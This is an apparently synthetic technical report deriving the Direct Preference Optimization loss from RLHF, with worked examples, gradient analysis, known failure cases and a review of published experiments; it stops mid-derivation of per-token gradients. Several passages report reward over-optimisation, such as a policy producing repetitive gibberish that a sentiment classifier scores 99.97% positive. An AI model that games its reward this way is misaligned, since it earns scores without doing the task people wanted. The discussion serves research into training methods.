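# Direct Preference Optimization: the loss, its treatment of tokens, and its known failures

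## Background: learning from pairs of responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first ChatGPT. Both methods start from the same data and, in theory, have the same objective. RLHF is the easiest place to start, because nearly every symbol in the DPO loss comes from it.

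Developers use these methods in post-training, the phase after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches format and instruction following; preference fine-tuning, which teaches style and other qualities that are hard to quantify; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO is a form of preference fine-tuning.

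### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a word from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi_\theta$.

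Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its probability is the product of these, 0.04. The logarithms are −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, which add up to −3.22, and most of that total comes from the improbable third token. Real responses are much longer. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.7, the response has a log probability of about −71, or a probability of roughly $10^{-31}$. Values this low are normal in training logs. Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long response usually has a lower log probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

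### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to prompts, and training raises the log probability of those responses. At each position, the update trains the policy to predict the one token that the human-written response contains. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used SFT on about 13,000 prompts as the first step in building InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

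SFT has no way to mark a response as bad. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) also points out that the SFT loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. And the loss rewards imitating every demonstration, including the poor ones.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

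A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Comparisons can have practical advantages over scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. They found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they had tried rating text from 1 to 10, but two competent labelers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing output.

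Comparisons are noisy too. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Their pairs were also not independent, because labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model they trained on it overfitted within a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

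To learn from such data one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses with the chance that a person prefers one of them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a real-valued reward $r(x, y)$ and sets

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

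where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. The model predicts that people prefer the second response to the first with probability 9/(9 + 1) = 90%, the third to the first with probability 2/(2 + 1) ≈ 67%, and the second to the third with probability 9/(9 + 2) ≈ 82%.

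The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Adding 5 to all three rewards changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

The model cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it gives each response a single number as its reward. It also predicts a probability of exactly 1 only when the difference between two rewards is infinite. A flexible reward model that sees one label per pair can therefore always fit that label slightly better by pushing the two rewards further apart. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people still make mistakes even when one option is far better.

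### The earlier pipeline: a reward model, then PPO

RLHF turns the pairs into a trained policy in two stages after SFT. The first stage fits a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a copy of the SFT model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its loss is the negative log probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the human choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

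A pair with equal rewards has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 2.20, and rises to 2.30 if it is lower by 2.20. Reward models trained this way predict preferences only roughly. Those of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time.

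The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probabilities of the tokens the policy chose. Ordinary gradient descent on the score does not work because the policy generates a response by choosing discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass through those choices.

The standard algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It works with an *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better a choice turned out than expected, and with the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO maximises

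$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

The clip function cuts the ratio off at the two bounds. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has grown by 20%, increasing it further does not raise the objective, which removes the incentive for a larger step based on one batch.

All this takes a lot of compute. PPO needs a further model, the critic, to estimate the advantage, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists among PPO's drawbacks. Training therefore involves four models: the policy, the reward model, the critic and the frozen reference model described below. Stiennon and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

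### The penalty for leaving the reference model

RLHF does not maximise the reward alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the SFT model from which training started. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from it:

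$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The quantity in the brackets is the *log-ratio* of a response. It is positive when the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy gives it less. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives them 0.5 each while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. The divergence is then 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37.

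The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy makes a response $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as probable as the reference model does, the log-ratio is 10 and the penalty is 1. The response's reward must be about 1 higher to offset this penalty, and in the Bradley–Terry model a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a preference of 73%. Log probabilities are sums over tokens, so log-ratios are too, and implementations such as InstructGPT's apply the penalty at each token.

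The penalty is needed mostly because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. In one experiment without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews as the reward. For each passage they show, the policy produced the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated as 99.97% positive. Adding a separate bonus for variety still produced gibberish with the same average score.

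The penalty also keeps the policy from settling on a single high-scoring response, because such a policy would be far from a reference model that gives many different responses. In the novel-continuation task, labelers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the reference model. When the pairs cover only some of the qualities that make a response good, the others have to come from the reference model.

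Maximising the learned reward can still make responses worse. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train summarisation policies with different penalty strengths $\beta$, then asked people to compare the output with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. The penalty delays it but, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prevents only the extreme cases.

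PPO's clipping can't replace the KL penalty, because it limits how far the policy moves in one update, but many updates can still take the policy far from where it began. A given $\beta$ doesn't fix the final distance either. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence. It is therefore important to measure the divergence of both runs when comparing them.

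### What a win rate measures

Most results on DPO are win rates. A judge compares the policy's response with a baseline response on prompts that were not in the training data, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the policy wins. A rate of 50% means the policy did as well as the baseline, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model, while Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries in their dataset.

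Human judges are slow and costly, and many researchers now use a language model instead. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 and checked its judgments against people's. When comparing summaries from DPO and PPO, human judges chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when instructed to judge only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when instructed to judge conciseness as well, so the wording of the instructions changed which method won. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did under the simpler prompt, and they used the other prompt for their main results.

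In single comparisons, GPT-4 with the simple prompt agreed with people 70% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4 with the better prompt and 65% for people with each other. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 with the simple prompt is a reliable judge, because random disagreements cancel out over many comparisons but a consistent bias toward longer responses does not.

A win rate also ignores how much better a response is, so it can rank policies differently from the average reward. Take the three responses with rewards 0, 2.20 and 0.69 again, with the first as the baseline. A policy that always gives the third response has an average reward of 0.69 and a win rate of 67%. Another policy gives the second response 35% of the time and the baseline otherwise. Its average reward is higher, at 0.77, but its win rate is lower, at 64%, counting ties as half a win. RLHF maximises the reward (less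 the penalty), but evaluators mostly report the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this same objective. The loss applies directly to the preference pairs, so training needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Training still has to raise the summed token log probabilities of the preferred response relative to those of the rejected one, and the pairs do not show which tokens made the difference. This report examines what DPO's loss does to those tokens, where it fails, and whether changing the weight of single tokens helps.

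## Deriving the DPO loss and computing it for one pair

For any reward function, an exact formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of its optimal policy, then substituted the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting loss contains only probabilities from the policy and the reference model.

### The optimal policy for a given reward

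Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r(x, y)$. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so the whole objective is a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ gives a quantity to minimise, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ moves the reward inside the logarithm:

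$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't generally add up to 1. Their sum is the *partition function*, and dividing by it produces a proper distribution $\pi^*$:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

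The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three earlier responses, with rewards 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69, then $Z(x) = (1 + 9 + 2)/3 = 4$.

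| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $r$ | 0 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| Reference probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $\exp(r/\beta)$ | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Optimal probability $\pi^*$ | 0.083 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | −1.39 | 0.81 | −0.69 |

With $\beta = 0.5$ the second response would get 94% of the probability instead of 75%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it would get more than 99.999%. Whether a given $\beta$ is strong or weak therefore depends on the size of the reward differences.

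For a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens. Even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of compute. The formula for $\pi^*$ is therefore of little direct use for training, so RLHF approximates the optimum with PPO.

### From the reward to the loss

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

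$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The table confirms this: adding log 4 ≈ 1.39 to each value in the last row gives back the rewards 0, 2.20 and 0.69.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

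The intractable sum is gone, and the only unknown left is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and chose its parameters by maximum likelihood, exactly as one fits a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)$$

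Here $\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the *implicit reward* of a response. The difference $m$ between the two implicit rewards is the *margin*, and the loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$.

The DPO loss averages over the dataset, whereas the RLHF objective averages over responses that the policy generates, so DPO needs no sampling during training. DPO also has no separate KL term. The constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model, as Liu and colleagues put it. The computation does not measure how far the policy has moved on responses outside the dataset.

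The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, each from the responses that remain. For the three responses above, the probability that a person ranks them second, third, first is 9/12 × 2/3 = 50%. $Z(x)$ also cancels in this model because every response in a ranking shares the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues give the corresponding loss. DPO can therefore train on rankings like InstructGPT's without splitting them into pairs.

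### Theorem 1: which rewards a policy can represent

Replacing a separate reward model with a log-ratio does not restrict the preferences that training can express, provided that $\beta > 0$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) > 0$ for every prompt and response (Rafailov et al., Theorem 1).

The theorem concerns classes of rewards. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if their difference depends only on the prompt, that is, if $r(x, y) - r'(x, y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, because $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ multiplies the numerator of $\pi^*$ and every term of $Z(x)$ alike. According to Theorem 1, every such class contains a reward of the form

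$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for some policy $\pi$. The proof takes any reward in the class and subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt and so does not leave the class. By the formula for the reward, what remains is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy. A companion proposition shows that each class contains only one reward of this form. It is the one for which the values $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ already add up to 1, as they do for the last row of the table: (0.25 + 2.25 + 0.5)/3 = 1.

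This fixes the level of the implicit reward, but the level doesn't measure quality. In the table, the third response has an implicit reward of −0.69, although people prefer it to the first 67% of the time. Its probability halves under the exact optimal policy, from 0.33 to 0.17, because the second response is better than both the first and the third. So a drop in the probability of a pair's preferred response during training doesn't by itself prove an error.

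Theorem 1 guarantees that a suitable policy exists among all possible probability distributions over responses, but not that a particular network can represent that policy or that a finite set of pairs is enough to find it.

### The gradient

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities contribute nothing to the gradient of the margin, and the chain rule gives

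$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\sigma(-m)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

(The appendix of the original paper prints the argument of $\sigma$ with the opposite sign. The version in its main text is correct.)

The difference in the inner brackets sets the direction of the update. A descent step moves along the gradient of the preferred response's log probability and against the gradient of the rejected response's log probability, with equal coefficients. The first term alone would give the SFT update on $y_w$.

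The *gradient weight* $\sigma(-m)$ scales a pair's gradient. It is near 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, and near 0 when the chosen response has a much higher reward. The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, so for any one pair it changes the size of the update but not its direction.

The factor $\beta$ appears twice, once in front and once inside the margin. A larger $\beta$ makes the first updates larger, but it also makes the gradient weight shrink sooner. The following values show the relation for $\beta = 0.1$, where the log-ratio difference is the log-ratio of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$:

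| Log-ratio difference | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient weight falls to 0.1 only after the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ have grown by a factor of $e^{22}$ relative to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.5$, a factor of $e^{4.4}$, about 80, is enough. As in training a reward model, the gradient from each pair always favors a larger margin, but it weakens as the margin grows.

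Rafailov and colleagues tested what happens without the gradient weight using a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, with an optional coefficient on the second term. When summarising Reddit posts, the model produced text such as "girl when when when", repeating the last word until the end, so they dropped the method from their summarisation and dialogue comparisons. This failure is unsurprising because a log probability has no lower limit. The objective can improve without limit by making the rejected response less probable, and the push to do so never weakens, whereas DPO's loss cannot go below zero. The reference model affects DPO's gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference model, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

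### One pair, step by step

Suppose that training has been running for a while with $\beta = 0.1$, and that both responses of a pair have four tokens. Subtracting the reference model's log probability from the policy's gives these log-ratios:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | +0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Rejected response | −1.2 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −1.4 |

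The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.1 × (−1.4) = −0.14. The margin is 0.06 − (−0.14) = 0.2. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.2) = -\log 0.550 = 0.598$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.450$.

If the reference model is the starting checkpoint, the policy and the reference model are the same at the start of training, so for every pair the log-ratios are 0, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 and the gradient weight is 0.5. If the first logged loss is clearly different, the two models are assigning different probabilities to the same text, usually because of a mistake in the setup.

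As pseudocode, with the numbers of the example in the comments:

```
def dpo_pair(policy_w, ref_w, policy_l, ref_l, beta):
    # each list holds one log probability per response token
    ratio_w = sum(p - r for p, r in zip(policy_w, ref_w))    #  0.6
    ratio_l = sum(p - r for p, r in zip(policy_l, ref_l))    # -1.4
    margin  = beta * (ratio_w - ratio_l)                     #  0.2
    loss    = -log_sigmoid(margin)                           #  0.598
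    weight  = sigmoid(-margin)                               #  0.450, for logging
    return loss, margin, weight
```

The lists cover the response tokens but not the prompt tokens. Gradients flow only through the policy's log probabilities. A built-in log-sigmoid function is safer than taking the logarithm of a sigmoid, because the sigmoid rounds to zero for very negative margins. The PyTorch function in the original paper does the same computation but takes log probabilities that are already summed, and it also returns the implicit rewards for logging.

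In this example, the rejected response contributes 1.4 of the log-ratio difference of 2.0, and its first token alone contributes 1.2. The loss depends only on the difference, so a pair with sums of −0.4 and −2.4 has the same margin, loss and gradient weight, even though its preferred response has become less probable than it was at the start. The next update multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability by 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, with a plus sign for the preferred response and a minus sign for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the same log-ratios, the margin would be 1.0, the loss 0.313 and the multiplier 0.134.

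### Where the equivalence with RLHF breaks down

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the policy can be any distribution, the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the preference pairs determine the reward. Language model training departs from these conditions in several ways.

The first shortfall is that a model with a few billion parameters cannot represent every possible distribution over responses to every prompt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then picks, from the implicit rewards the network can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Closeness is averaged over the pairs in the dataset, so the result depends on which pairs appear most often.

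The counterexample has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so all three start at 1/3. The second response is the best, so $\theta$ should become negative. But nearly all the preference pairs compare the first response with the third. People prefer the first in 73% of these, and DPO can match that rate only by setting $\beta\theta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ becomes 0.1, which makes the best response less probable and lowers the average reward from 1 to about 0.97. RLHF with the correct reward would move $\theta$ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to 1.02. DPO fails here even with no label noise, enough data and a perfect optimiser.

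One parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction, and the example doesn't show how much the problem affects real models. Gopalan and colleagues offer evidence from larger models using AuxDPO, a variant that adds a trainable correction to each implicit reward. After training on a general preference dataset, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.3% on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO. The gain is large, but the extra trainable terms could help for reasons other than the one in the theory.

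Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a more favourable result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*: RLHF and DPO return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and the network can represent the best policy. They then ran an experiment that matched these conditions as closely as they could, using Pythia models and the Reddit summarisation data. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. They used DPO for both methods to avoid comparing two different optimisers. One run trained on the original pairs and the other on on-policy pairs. To make each on-policy pair, the policy wrote 25 summaries for a prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became the pair.

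The on-policy run clearly won, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds, although its labels contained no human information beyond the original pairs. This may be partly because a separate reward model is easier to learn. On held-out pairs, it predicted preferences better than a reward model made from summed token log probabilities, and subtracting a reference model's log probabilities lowered the latter's accuracy further. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is a simpler function to learn than writing one, so training a reward model first narrows the search. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Under Theorem 1, a log-ratio can represent any reward, but a network may still learn a reward less accurately in that form.

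The loss also has no term for responses outside the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three responses and a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. The loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second has probability 0, so a policy that gives the first response 10% and the third, which nobody judged, 90% has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO could not produce that policy, because the reference model in the example gives the third response a probability of exactly 0. That zero breaks an assumption of Theorem 1, and the softmax layer of a language model does not output exact zeros, so the example does not refute the theorem. The problem remains when the reference probability is merely small, because the loss still does not include the third response. In the paper's larger simulation,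 with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO, whose KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, kept such responses rare.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives $y_w$ a higher probability than $y_l$, and that a poor reference model can prevent this. The closed form shows when it happens:

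$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model's log probability is 30 lower for $y_w$ than for $y_l$. About 85 extra tokens in $y_w$, each with a probability of 0.7, are enough to produce this gap. With a reward difference of 2.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the second term is 22 and the sum is −8, so the optimal policy still makes the rejected response about 3,000 times as probable as the preferred one.

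The calculation is right, but it does not distinguish DPO from RLHF, because the substitution into the Bradley–Terry model is an identity whatever the sign of the result, and both methods have the same optimum in this example, at −8. Yang and colleagues themselves describe the RLHF outcome as the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty. They also argue that weak gradients can trap a DPO policy in the region where the rejected response is more probable. The gradient weight starts at 0.5 however poor the reference model is, and in the example it falls to 0.047 by the time the two responses are equally probable, which slows training considerably but does not stop it. A low DPO loss in a training log means that the policy favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the reference model does, but the policy may still be more likely to generate $y_l$.

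### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their default settings were $\beta = 0.1$, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, reached after a warm-up of 150 steps. For summarisation they used $\beta = 0.5$.

The most controlled experiment measured how much reward each method obtains for a given KL divergence. The task was to continue the first few words of a film review with positive text. An SFT version of GPT-2-large generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave six pairs per opening. The classifier also served as the true reward, which researchers usually have to estimate. The researchers did 22 training runs with different penalty strengths or random seeds and evaluated each one every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at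 every KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. Since both methods have the same objective, this is evidence that DPO optimised it more efficiently in this setting, which involved short texts, a single quality to optimise and labels without human noise.

For summarisation, DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and used Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures PPO's win rate fell as low as that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. DPO also beat the best result from sampling many SFT summaries and keeping the one with the highest learned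 reward. SFT on the preferred summaries alone brought no significant gain. The researchers had barely tuned $\beta$, so 61% may understate what DPO could do.

They then tested the same two policies, without further training, on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, while PPO's did so in 26% and 23%. DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar text, although PPO had also trained on additional unlabeled posts. Both policies lost most comparisons, and results from one pair of policies on one new dataset are weak evidence about transfer in general.

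For the dialogue task, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected final response. They had no SFT model to use as the reference, so they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the preferred responses in the test data. The comparison with PPO is weak because the only PPO model available did no better than the base Pythia model under any prompt they tried. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest learned reward. DPO did about as well as this method.

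GPT-4, the judge, also made mistakes. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then described a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's response, "11", calling it direct and accurate.

DPO's win rate on dialogue rose quickly, then fell slightly late in training. Rafailov and colleagues asked in their discussion whether this decrease was over-optimisation, and left the question to later work.

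Later comparisons with PPO came out differently. Xu and colleagues first tuned PPO. Their SFT model, built on the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems. PPO with batches of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%, so whether PPO helped or harmed depended only on the settings. On the Anthropic dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred responses from the tuned PPO to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties.

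The gap was much wider on the harder problems of the CodeContests dataset, where the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO solved 22.4% and DPO solved none. Much of the DPO model's output was meaningless code. However, PPO learned from test results on its own programs, while the DPO pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so the conditions were not equal. Tuning also matters for DPO. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning it for their experiments and obtained win rates on Reddit summaries well above those of the original paper.

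## How the loss treats each token

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Let

$$a_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

be the log-ratio of token $t$. With superscripts for the preferred response, of $T_w$ tokens, and the rejected one, of $T_l$ tokens, the margin becomes

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} a_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} a_t^l\right]$$

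The loss is still $-\log \sigma(m)$. Its derivatives with respect to single log-ratios are

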